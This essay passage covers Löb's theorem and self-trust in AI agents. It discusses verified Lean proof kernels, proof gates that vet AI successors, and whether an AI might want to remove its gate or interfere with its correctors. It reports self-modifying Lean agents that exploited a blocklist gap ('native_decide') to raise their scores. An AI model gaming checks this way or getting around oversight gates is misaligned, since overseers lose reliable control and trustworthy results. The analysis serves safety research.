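*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, by Seth Ahrenbach, applies Löb's theorem to the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. Here □X means "the agent believes X". Necessitation, distribution and introspection all hold in the usual logic of belief, so Löb's theorem holds too if the agent can think about sentences like L. The logic then becomes inconsistent, because it also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction.

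```
1.  □⊥ → ⊥            the agent believes no contradiction
2.  □(□⊥ → ⊥)         necessitation, 1
3.  □⊥                Löb's theorem, 2
4.  ⊥                 from 1 and 3
```

The usual logic of knowledge fails even more simply. It has the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. This is a reflection principle for every statement, and it implies that the agent knows everything.

Ahrenbach's two logics drop introspection, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. Instead, one logic requires that if an agent believes X, its beliefs must be consistent with its knowing X. The other requires only that the agent's knowledge be consistent with its knowing X. In both logics, the proof of Löb's theorem fails at line 6.

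A logic without introspection is a plausible model of human belief, since people often don't know their own minds, but it helps A much less. Provability in T must satisfy introspection, because any system that includes Peano arithmetic can verify that it can check its own proofs. An agent that acts on proofs in T therefore can't drop the rule, and the paper doesn't describe a different agent that could approve a successor. Ahrenbach even leaves open whether agents based on these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

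### A dispute about whether the obstacle is real

In 2021 a critic argued online that the obstacle rests on a mistake. On this view, no formal system can establish that its own symbols match the world, so every agent that acts on its reasoning already assumes, outside its logic, that what it proves is true. It can extend the same assumption to proofs in T from any source, including a successor, which removes the obstacle. The critic compared the obstacle to David Hume's problem of induction, in which logic alone can't justify expecting the future to resemble the past, though people still make predictions.

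Abram Demski, who has worked on these problems for years, objected in the comments that if the assumption affects what the agent does, it works like an extra axiom, "T is sound". The agent then reasons in a stronger system than T. It can trust successors that use T, but not successors that use the stronger system, so it still can't trust an agent like itself. If the assumption doesn't affect what the agent does, it can't help. Demski repeatedly asked how the proposed agent would behave differently from the one in the 2013 paper.

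The critic answered that both agents could hold the extra belief and still accept only proofs in T. Demski thought this either made the successor less capable or left A unable to prove in T that it should hand over control. The critic considered it absurd to define trust so that an agent fails to trust itself.

Demski later conceded that he had been stubborn about that definition, and that the 2013 paper had said only that Löb's theorem seems, naively, to present an obstacle. Another commenter suggested that Demski and the critic had been discussing different things. The critic had shown that an agent may sensibly rely on proofs in T, and Demski had defended a theorem about agents that must justify every decision, including the decision to delegate, inside T.

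That reading seems right. A person can build an agent that accepts any checked proof, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out. But the trust then comes from the person, and the agent can't extend it by its own reasoning to a successor with a new system. The commenter added that a successor could be wrapped in a proof checker, and the next successor in another, which gives less than full trust but may be as much as anyone can get.

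### Accurate, trusted and as good as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply the same kind of self-reference to the relation between people and AI. They prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once, but the result depends on how they define these terms.

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
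- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses a program that queries the AI system, A, about the program itself and then does the opposite of what A answers. In its simplest form, the proof assumes that A always answers and gives the same answer each time.

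```python
def g():
    if A(g) == "always halts":
        while True:
            pass          # run forever
    return 0
```

If A answers that g always halts, g runs forever, so A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, and g returns 0 and halts. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this that g halts, but A can't give that answer without being wrong.

The same method applies to programs that might enter a harmful state. If A always finishes, never enters such a state itself, and is accurate and trusted, then people can certify some harmless programs that A can't. Limiting the time doesn't remove this gap, because for any time limit there is a problem that A can solve only by running for almost the whole time, although people who trust A have a short proof of the answer.

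A similar limit holds without perfect accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that give probabilities, which only have to be within 0.25 of the truth. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

The result depends much more on the definition of human-level reasoning, under which one contrived program is enough to disqualify a system that beats every person at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a disqualified system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The result gives no reason to expect AI to fall short of people at mathematics or programming in practice.

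People can strictly prove only "if A is accurate, then g halts", and nothing prevents A from proving that too. People remove the "if" by trusting A, which here means assuming that A is accurate. This assumption amounts to a reflection principle for A. They therefore reason in a stronger system than A does, just as T₁ is stronger than T₀, and if their trust is misplaced, their conclusion is unjustified. Another AI that assumed A was accurate could reach the same answer, though a new version of g would then defeat that AI.

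This limit applies to people too. Someone could write a program that asks a particular person whether it halts and then does the opposite, so that person could never correctly answer that it halts. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't mean to show that human reasoning is superior. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs that consult an AI about themselves may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. A successor that asks its predecessor for approval would be one such program, although it would cause this problem only if it did the opposite of what the predecessor answered.

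## Proof checkers verified inside proof assistants

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving all of its own reflection principles. But a system with one extra axiom can prove them for a copy of itself without that axiom, as T₁ can for T₀. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) did this in HOL4, the proof assistant that now checks Sequent's proofs. Benja Fallenstein worked at MIRI. Ramana Kumar, then at the University of Cambridge, published the false Collatz disproof in 2026.

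### A reflection principle in HOL4

HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), and Fallenstein and Kumar worked with two copies of it. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 checks proofs. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic, written as definitions inside HOL4, so that HOL4 can prove theorems about what inner HOL proves. For almost any formula φ, their software produces a theorem of this form:

```
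If a large enough strongly inaccessible cardinal exists,
and inner HOL proves φ, then φ.
```

Kumar and others had already proved a soundness theorem, which states that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of it, meaning every interpretation of its symbols that makes the axioms true. But a model of inner HOL consists of sets that stand for numbers, programs and so on, and HOL4's user wants to know about the numbers and programs themselves. So Fallenstein and Kumar build a model that matches outer HOL, assigning each object, such as the number 3, its own distinct set. A program then works through φ from its smallest parts upwards, proving at each stage that the inner and outer meanings agree.

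The inaccessible cardinal supplies enough sets for the model. In earlier work, Kumar had to assume a model of set theory directly, and MIRI's announcement describes the cardinal as a simpler axiom that implies such a model exists. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, if φ is "0 = 1", the theorem states that inner HOL never proves a contradiction, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem HOL can't prove that about itself without an extra assumption.

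The assumption also limits how many times the reasoning can repeat. For example, an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file might be allowed to replace itself with an updated version. It could require a proof that each update is safe, plus a simple check that the update leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. One reflection principle is then enough. If updates may also change the replacement mechanism, approving one requires reasoning about the proofs that the new version will accept. But proofs in inner HOL can't use the cardinal assumption, so the second version can't approve a third the way the first approved the second.

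Fallenstein and Kumar solve this with a counter t, much like the κ of parametric polymorphism. Their reflection principle for updates is, in outline:

```
For every version v, if inner HOL proves
    "for all t, if t nested inaccessible cardinals exist,
     v and its successors stay safe for t updates",
then for all t, if t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals exist,
     v and its successors stay safe for t updates.
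```

Suppose the first version installs an update only if inner HOL proves the quoted statement about it. To show that the first version stays safe for t + 1 updates, it's enough to show that everything it might install stays safe for t. The principle provides this if t + 1 cardinals exist. The first version therefore meets the same standard that its updates must meet, and each update can repeat the argument for the next. Every additional update requires one more cardinal. Proving safety for every number of updates requires assuming that the cardinals exist for every t, which follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger cardinal that set theorists also study.

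The automation takes about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. It improved on the 2013 theory because HOL4 checked every step, but Fallenstein and Kumar left the self-modifying system to future work. An older prover, Milawa, could already replace its whole proof checker. It required a proof that the new checker accepted nothing the old one couldn't prove, so an update could make Milawa faster but not stronger. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to require only that a new checker be sound.

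### lean4lean

Bugs gave Lean's developers a more practical reason to turn to verified checkers. Carneiro (2024) recounts in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole history. Lean 4 rewrote most of the system and added kernel features for speed, which introduced some soundness bugs. The rewrite also made the old independent checkers unusable.

Carneiro's replacement, lean4lean, was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. It could check all of Mathlib but ran 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel. It is written in Lean, so people can prove theorems about it. A full correctness proof has to define Lean's rules, show that they are consistent, and show that the program accepts only what the rules allow.

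A checker computes one type for each expression, so its correctness proof needs some version of unique typing, the claim that any two types of the same expression are equal under Lean's rules. Carneiro had published a proof of this, then found a mistake in it. The proof sorted derivations into levels and assumed that combining one at level 3 with one at level 5 gives level 5, but the result can be at level 8. The consistency of Lean's logic could still be proved another way, but unique typing became a conjecture again.

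In July 2026 lean4lean's correctness proof still didn't cover data types, and lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel in that part of the code. De Moura said that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug, which is some evidence that verification can catch bugs that a second implementation misses. By early December Breitner had heard rumours that the theory was complete, but AI had done the work and Carneiro had not yet published it.

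### From a checker that justifies each step to con-leche

On July 30, two days after the report of the Collatz bug, Joachim Breitner began trying a different approach with Claude, a checker that would justify each of its steps as it ran. It would interpret every Lean expression e as a set, written [e], and prove statements about those sets in a small, simple logic. Whenever the checker simplified an expression, it would prove that the meaning stayed the same, and whenever it found that e had type t, it would prove that [e] is a member of [t].

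After a few weeks this checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow, partly because of simple function calls. To replace "add 1, applied to 3" with "3 + 1", the checker had to prove that "add 1" is a function and that it accepts 3 as an input. The set-theoretic facts it already had didn't always imply this, so it had to work out the types again. Breitner calls such extra work a "certification tax". The attempt did produce the tool that rebuilds Lean's data types from five basic ones.

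A verified checker avoids the overhead because its algorithm is proved correct once, before anyone runs it. Con-leche is the first verified Lean kernel written in Lean. Claude wrote the program and its proof, under what de Moura describes as heavy supervision by Breitner. Con-leche shipped with Lean in mid-October, eleven weeks after Breitner's first experiment, whereas lean4lean had already taken years.

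The proof follows a model that Carneiro had worked out. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. A true statement becomes a set with one member and a false statement becomes the empty set. The theorem is then, in outline:

```
Assume the set theory used for the model is consistent.
If con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs,
that collection has a model in the set theory.
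```

Suppose con-leche accepted a proof of "0 = 1". In Lean, a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves, so a model would have to interpret this proof as a member of the set for "0 = 1". That set is empty, so no such model exists, and the theorem rules this out. Trying to prove the theorem would also have exposed a missing check like the one in the July bug, because the attempt would have got stuck on the contradictory data type, which has no model either.

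The theorem covers the algorithm but not the compiler that turns it into a running program or the library that does arithmetic on large numbers. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. The two programs depend on different compilers, so a compiler bug that made one accept an invalid proof would be unlikely to affect the other in the same way.

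The theorem would also hold for a checker that rejected every proof, so tests have to show that con-leche accepts valid ones. In late November, con-leche gave no wrong answers on the Lean Kernel Arena's scored tests, though it declined to judge 3 of the 97 invalid proofs and 6 of the 150 valid ones. Lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also wrongly rejected 7 valid ones, which is inconvenient but can't make anyone believe a false theorem.

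Although con-leche is verified, at its release it needed 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, and it finished in about 100 seconds on eight threads. In the Arena's November figures, which convert instruction counts into processor time, the official kernel took 33.7 minutes to check Mathlib, con-leche took 17.0 and con-ron took 9.6. The fastest of the 36 checkers took about one minute.

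### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche soon had a much more important proof to check. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Mathlib already contained the statement, which is equivalent to this:

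```lean
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
  riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2. The two other conditions exclude the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the number 1, where the function has no ordinary value. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition before the proof existed, so nobody had to check a new translation.

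Compiling such a large proof can be a serious obstacle. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its Fermat formalization, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. Xena describes how Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. For the Riemann proof, Andrew Sutherland of MIT published an exported copy, a 62 GB file of plain data that others could check without compiling anything. By the evening of the release, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, could report these results:

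| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files; a slower check of the exported copy was still running |
| nanoda | Accepted the exported copy in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest development version | Accepted the exported copy in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all compiled files, five of them only with a higher step limit |
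| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined |

The shipped versions declined the proof because they didn't yet support one of its data types, whose objects can contain functions that return more objects of the same type. The consistency theorem allows this kind of failure. The newer con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions and theorems) in the file. Its comparison mode, which does the same job as `comparator`, also confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the one in Mathlib.

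The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, which con-ron had also checked. The communities mention the verified checkers because Nanoda and the official kernel implement the same logic, so both could accept a false theorem if that logic were flawed. The proofs about con-leche and con-ron also address that possibility.

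### Why the assumption about set theory has to stay

If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove without an added assumption that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. Con-leche implements Lean's logic and accepts all of Mathlib, so such a proof would amount to Lean proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Better provers can't remove the assumption. Lean could prove without an added assumption that a checker for a much weaker logic is consistent, but that checker would reject many ordinary Lean proofs.

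The assumption also has to be strong. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proved that even a small part of Lean's logic, with no axiom except that every statement is true or false, can prove that ZF is consistent. ZF is the usual set theory without the axiom of choice. Logicians had expected that if Lean's logic lost its own version of that axiom, it would be much weaker than ZF.

Because Lean can prove ZF consistent, ZF can't prove Lean consistent. If ZF contained a contradiction, Lean could check it and prove ZF inconsistent too, which would make Lean inconsistent. So if Lean is consistent, ZF is too, and ZF can prove this implication. If ZF proved Lean consistent, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem if ZF is consistent.

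Con-leche's proof lets a user trust set theory with inaccessible cardinals instead of a complicated program and the unusual logic it implements. A contradiction in that set theory would be a major discovery in mathematics, whereas people found several bugs in the official kernel in 2026 alone.

### An old kernel that vouches for a new one

The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which looks circular because that kernel's bugs were the reason for building con-leche. If the kernel can accept a false theorem, the theorem about con-leche might be false too.

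Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the July bug or the six that Lean's developers fixed after it, so triggering such a bug by accident is unlikely. But Claude wrote the proof, so other kernels should check it too, as they should any unreviewed AI proof.

Other kernels seem to have checked con-leche's correctness proof. One of the Arena's tests, a 669 MB file named con-leche, appears to be an export of the project. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted it, including nanoda and lean4lean. The only two that rejected it also reject Lean's standard library. Con-leche accepted the file too, but this is weak evidence that it is correct, because a broken checker that accepted everything would also accept its own correctness proof. Some of the 27 checkers are variants of one another, so their results are not all independent.

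| Possible error | Does an independent kernel such as nanoda help? | Do con-leche and con-ron help? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming mistake in the official kernel | Yes, unless the same proof also exploits a mistake in nanoda | Yes, and their proofs rule out such mistakes in their own algorithm |
| Flaw in Lean's logic | No, because it follows the same rules | Yes, if the set theory is consistent |
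| Bug in Lean's compiler or runtime | Yes, because nanoda is written in Rust | Con-ron does; con-leche alone doesn't |
| Contradiction in the set theory | No | No |
| Theorem that doesn't mean what its readers think | No | No |

Independent kernels and verified ones therefore protect against different errors, and using both removes most of the circularity. A false theorem would have to exploit separate mistakes in the official kernel and nanoda, as the Collatz disproof did, and also get past con-leche. Getting past con-leche would require a flaw in Lean's compiler or the set theory, or an error in con-leche's own proof that every kernel checking it had missed. This is possible but much harder than finding one missing check.

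Con-leche's proof needs upkeep because Lean's developers are simplifying the official kernel's logic, and each change could make the proof obsolete. Breitner reviews the changes, makes the same ones in con-leche, and repairs its proof to make sure that no new hole appears. The external kernels also can't keep up with the largest Lean projects. One repository already has more than 50 million lines, and some people in the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion.

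## Whether an AI can vet its successors with a proof assistant

Claude wrote con-leche, the verified Lean kernel, along with a proof about it that other kernels could check. An AI could similarly propose its own replacement by writing a new program and giving a proof assistant a proof that the program is safe. Löb's theorem blocks some versions of this plan but doesn't affect others.

Suppose an AI controls the valve of the 1,000-litre water tank and wants to hand the job to a faster program. The safety rule is that no program may order the valve open while the tank holds more than 990 litres.

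### Proving that one successor is safe

In the simplest version, a small program called a gate decides whether the replacement goes ahead.

```
gate(candidate, proof):
    claim = "candidate never orders the valve open above 990 litres"
    if the kernel accepts proof as a proof of claim:
        install candidate
    else:
        keep the current program
```

The claim is about one program's code, like the no-crash theorem about cJSON. The gate runs the kernel on a finished proof. This doesn't require inferring that something is true because another agent has proved it, so it needs no reflection principle and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Every replacement needs its own proof. The AI's motives and how it found the proof don't matter, as long as it can't get the kernel to accept an invalid proof.

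*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* treats this kind of checking as a paradox. A machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same formal system. When the assistant announces a proof, the machine can't act on the announcement alone. It has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows what the result will be. In 2013 this looked like a serious waste of effort. Con-leche checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in only a few minutes, so for any proof that someone has written out, the paradox now causes little more than a short delay.

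If the successor is a neural network, nobody can prove the claim from its weights. The candidate then has to include a small program that sits between the network and the valve and enforces the limit, and the gate checks a proof about that program. The tank theorem has this arrangement, which leaves everything else the network does unchecked.

A proof gate also avoids the accumulation of small risks over many self-modifications, the problem that first attracted MIRI to proof. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares such a gate with a classifier, a program that estimates whether a change is safe and is sometimes wrong. To keep the total risk under a fixed limit forever, the classifier has to become stricter until it rejects almost everything. The paper calculates that across a million proposed changes a classifier could gain at most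 about 87 units of improvement, compared with about 500,000 for a proof gate. The second figure holds only if proofs can be found for a large share of the proposals, which nobody has shown for changes to a real AI system.

### What a safe gate has to reject

No gate can approve every good successor and also reject every bad one. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove this with a candidate that consults the gate about itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for. For the tank, it would look like this:

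```
candidate():
    if gate(candidate) == "install":
        keep the valve open
    else:
        obey the 990-litre rule
```

If the gate installs this program, the tank overflows, but if the gate rejects it, the gate has turned away a program that obeys the rule. The argument works for any gate that always reaches a decision and any measure of quality that depends only on how programs behave. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help, because a computer could try every sequence of flips and turn a gate that is usually right into one that is always right. Asking the gate only to find one good candidate in a list fails too, because whoever writes the list can build the same trick into it.

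A proof gate rejects some good successors, including this candidate and every safe program whose proof nobody has found. That is a reasonable choice for a water tank. Cheap provers help most by reducing the number of safe programs rejected for lack of a proof. They don't make the gate safer, because it already rejected every program without one.

Moser and colleagues also consider a gate that uses a test it can always finish, such as running each candidate for a limited time. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true one, even though the gate is perfect by the standard of the test. This is a risk for any gate that measures performance. It can't happen to the tank's gate as long as the rule itself is right, because each proof covers everything the program could ever do with the valve.

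### A successor that approves its own successors

Now suppose there is no separate gate. The AI, A, hands the valve to B, which may later install a third program, C, if it finds a proof that C is safe. Before approving B, A would ideally establish two things.

```
1. If B installs C, then B's checker accepted a proof that C is safe.
2. If B's checker accepted a proof that C is safe, then C is safe.
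```

Suppose an AI, A, is vetting a successor, B, that is meant to install a program only if a checker accepts a proof that the program is safe. To trust B, A needs to prove two things. The first is that the instruction in B's code that installs a program can run only after the checker has returned "accept". A prover can establish this in much the same way as it would establish that a server never grants access without a password. The second is a reflection principle for B's proof system, which states that whatever the system proves is true. If A uses the same system, Löb's theorem prevents A from proving this principle in general, and a better prover would not help because no such proof exists.

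James Payor, a researcher who has worked on proof-based cooperation, found a way to use only claims of the first kind. Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a program that is either offered chocolate, which it should accept, or shown another program's source code and asked whether to accept that program as its successor. The aim is for every later program in the chain to still accept chocolate. In the tank example, accepting chocolate corresponds to obeying the 990-litre rule.

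Under the obvious definition, a program is good if it obeys the rule and so does every program in any chain of approved successors that starts from it. Suppose a program accepts Y whenever the formal system T proves that Y is good. This program is good only if every Y that T proves good is good. Some Ys openly break the rule, and T can prove that they aren't good. For such a Y, the condition means that T never proves Y good, which is equivalent to T being consistent. T can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the program is good, and the program can't approve a copy of itself.

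Payor changes the definition so that it refers to proofs of goodness in place of goodness.

```
good(X)  =  X obeys the 990-litre rule, and
            for every Y that X accepts, T proves good(Y)
```

The program again accepts Y whenever T proves good(Y). To show that the program is good, T now has to prove that whenever T proves good(Y), T proves good(Y). That is trivially true, so the program can approve a copy of itself, that copy can approve another, and so on.

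The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", which Gödel's coding allows. A commenter worried that several definitions might fit the same description, so that a program would trust its exact copies but distrust similar programs. The commenter then noticed that Löb's theorem helps the agent here, because it makes all such definitions provably equivalent.

T proves only that C will have a proof of goodness. Concluding that the tank won't overflow also requires assuming that T is sound at every link in the chain. The program can't supply that assumption, but a person who trusts Lean's logic can. The method therefore suits an owner who already trusts T and wants to know that the AI won't get stuck when it tries to replace itself. It is less useful to an agent that wants to be certain, by its own reasoning, that the tank is safe.

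Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone proposed the idea about 13 years earlier. The method fails if B accepts C after proving only that a proof of C's goodness exists. A would then have to show that if T proves "T proves good(C)", then T proves good(C), which is another reflection principle.

A successor that acts on failing to find a proof causes a different difficulty. Suppose B opens the valve unless it finds, within k symbols, a proof that opening it would break the rule. To predict that B will open the valve, A has to prove that B's search will find no such proof. Duclaux and colleagues met this problem when formalizing games between programs that read each other's code. For any fixed length n, their system can prove that no proof of n symbols or fewer leads to a contradiction, by checking every case. Logicians know that the length of this proof must be at least some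 fixed power of n, but not whether about n symbols would be enough. Until someone settles this, the outcomes of several of the games are unknown, and Duclaux and colleagues prove only what would follow from each answer.

### Replacing the checker

The AI might also propose a new checker, perhaps because the old one is slow. If the new checker accepts only theorems that the old one's system could already prove, that is again a fact about two programs, and the AI can prove it without claiming that either program is correct. People who trusted the old checker then have no reason to trust the new one less. The prover Milawa allowed replacements of this kind. An AI could speed up its checker this way any number of times.

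A checker that can prove more needs new axioms, and the old system usually can't show that they are true. Mathematicians have good reasons to accept the assumption about set theory behind con-leche's correctness theorem, but an AI that acts only on proofs couldn't use those reasons, because they aren't a proof.

The same problem arises when AI supervisors oversee other supervisors. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a tower of AI systems, each certifying the one below and each able to rewrite itself. It proves that no procedure can decide in every case whether a supervisor will still certify correctly after its next rewrite. Proofs about particular supervisors, such as con-leche, are still possible, but adding another layer to the tower won't yield a supervisor that can judge every possible rewrite.

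### Keeping the gate outside the agent

Both difficulties disappear if people put the gate, including its proof checker, where the AI can't change it. B can then propose C but can't install it. C has to pass the same gate as B did, with its own proof, so A doesn't have to trust B's judgement.

People now have to trust that the proof assistant's kernel is sound, that the 990-litre rule is the right one, and that nothing can get around the gate. Whether the AI can get around the gate depends partly on code, and a proof like those about the xv6 kernel could settle much of that question. Proving that the tank stays safe through every future replacement requires one reflection principle, as in Fallenstein and Kumar's example of an operating system with a fixed update mechanism, but people can assume that principle without needing it inside the AI's own system.

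The obstacle returns if the AI has to justify the gate by its own reasoning, because it would then have to prove the second of the two claims about B's checker for the gate's checker instead. It also returns if the AI has to improve the gate in ways other than speed. For example, if the valve slows down, the limit has to drop to 960 litres. The AI might notice this before anyone else, but no kernel can confirm it, so somebody has to inspect the valve and change the specification.

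One compromise lets the system make its own rules stricter but never looser. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* describes a working system of this kind.

In that 2026 paper, an automatic checker examines every state of a simplified model of the software and confirms that no action can skip the safety controls. The developers also run the checker on deliberately broken models to make sure it can report a failure. The system's self-improvement loop "can only tighten itself". In the tank example, such a system could lower the limit from 990 litres to 960 without anyone's approval. It could also lower the limit to zero, which would satisfy every proof but leave the tank empty.

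### Lean agents that rewrite themselves

In July 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh built a self-modifying AI with a fixed gate (*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*). They started with an agent that makes one attempt at a Lean proof, checks it once and stops. The agent can rewrite its prompts, its tools, its method of working and the code that controls how it rewrites the rest. The underlying language model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, stays the same.

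The trusted runtime, a separate program that the agent can't edit, decides what counts as success. It ignores the agent's reports and rechecks each proof with a fixed copy of Lean. It rejects any proof that uses `sorry`. It also rejects any answer that contains new top-level commands, so the agent can't swap in an easier theorem. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of the files, and the runtime rejects or reverts any attempted change to its own files.

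In each of 15 generations, the system produced up to three new agents. Those that ran without crashing and returned answers in the right format then attempted 76 problems, and agents with higher scores were more likely to become parents of later ones. As the best agent mastered the problems, the system replaced them with harder ones. A comparison run kept the same 76 problems throughout. Li and colleagues then tested selected agents on 244 high-school competition problems from miniF2F that neither run had used.

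| Agent | Share of the 244 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 12.7% |
| Generation 2 | 38.9% |
| Generation 9 | 11.9% |
| Generation 13 | 40.6% |
| Generation 15 | 45.1% |
| Best agent from the run with fixed problems | 32.0% |

These numbers come from a single run of each kind, so some of the difference between 45.1 and 32.0 percent may be luck. Goedel-Architect, the best workflow designed by people, solves 99.2 percent with a different language model. Most of the gain came from agents learning simple habits, such as reading Lean's error messages and trying again, and checking that a theorem existed in the library before citing it. Several agents tried to break problems into smaller lemmas, but they had trouble putting the pieces back together, and those versions mostly died out.

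This system has a fixed gate outside the agent, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But the gate checks the successors' answers and proves nothing about their code. That is enough for theorem proving, where a bad successor can only fail to solve problems. The generation 9 agent did worse than the initial agent, but this caused no harm. If the agents controlled a water tank, a bad successor could flood the room before anyone compared its score with its predecessor's. The method would work there only if something could check each command before it reached the valve.

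The run also shows that self-improvement adapts to whatever a gate allows. Several high-scoring agents learned to try `native_decide` early. This command makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the runtime's blocklist doesn't include it. There is no sign that any agent exploited a compiler bug, but the agents enlarged the trusted base without being told to, because it raised their scores. A list of permitted axioms, like the one `comparator` uses, would have closed this gap.

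### Does cheap proof help with self-trust?

One view is that making proofs easier to produce revives only external verification, because present AI systems don't choose their actions by proving things. At Pittsburgh, for example, a language model proposed rewrites of the agents, test scores determined which were kept, and Lean only checked the answers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Löbian obstacle to language models that improve themselves, and replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

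Abram Demski, who spent years on the logical version of the problem, has also moved away from it. He wrote that he lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem because results about probability seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. He thinks proving safety properties of a whole system is more promising than requiring a proof for every action.

On the other view, easier proof makes the theory of self-trust worth revisiting, because a gate limits what an AI can do to itself but the AI might still want to remove the gate. Demski and colleagues therefore ask when an agent would not want to change itself. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't choose to modify the other, given the chance. The same question applies to an AI and its successor, a person and an AI, and an AI that might be tempted to interfere with the people who want to correct it.

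Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire plan at once. It assumes that results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it came to do it. If the agent could gain by rewriting itself to stop filling at 960 litres, it could gain just as much by planning to stop at 960 litres, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance doesn't have to trust its future self.

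A second theorem covers an agent that makes one choice at a time and doesn't know its later choices in advance, but it needs stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one future response, and the agent must value its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. The paper compares the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and notes that it almost defeats the purpose. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken that assumption by allowing errors in the agent's estimates that shrink towards zero, on average, as it learns.

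Neither theorem uses Löb's theorem or needs a proof assistant to apply. Making proofs easier to produce could still help with this kind of research. Demski once complained that language models were worse than useless for work on tiling because they produced good-looking arguments at the expense of correctness. Lean removes much of that problem because its kernel rejects invalid proofs, however convincing they look.

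Researchers have begun to work this way. Claude agents wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. People designed the definitions and theorem statements, and a reader has to trust ten of those definitions and an existing library of logic. An earlier Lean project, ModalAgents, covered similar programs without limiting the length of the programs' proofs. Moser and colleagues formalized their theorems about gates and searches. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) comes with a Lean project that adds no axioms, but some links between its definitions and the standard theory of computation have not been formalized.

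A result by Payor may matter for both logical and probabilistic agents. It resembles Löb's theorem, but its proof is shorter and does not need introspection, the rule that whatever is provable is provably provable.

```
If T proves □(□X → X) → X, then T proves X.

1.  X → (□X → X)              true of any X
2.  □X → □(□X → X)            necessitation and distribution, 1
3.  □(□X → X) → X             the assumption
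4.  □X → X                    from 2 and 3
5.  □(□X → X)                 necessitation, 4
6.  X                         from 3 and 5
```

Payor's lemma needs no self-referential sentence. On his site, James Payor sums up the idea behind it as "cooperate when you can prove your opponents would cooperate if you did". Demski hopes the lemma can replace Löb's theorem in results about cooperation, which he expects to matter for tiling.

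Some open questions are now quite concrete. In *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, Levine (2026) asks how much longer a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem must be than a proof of its hypothesis. An answer with explicit numbers would show how large a proof search two programs need before they cooperate. Questions like this suit a strong prover because they are already stated precisely.

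Finding the right definitions is the harder part of the theory, and the evidence that this work is reviving is weak. Demski and colleagues can only conjecture which further rules of rational belief would give a more realistic theorem about an agent that learns by thinking longer, and a proof assistant cannot choose those rules. Demski expects progress to need both new concepts and new proofs. So for now, easier proving helps people check an AI's successors much more than it helps an AI decide whether to trust them.

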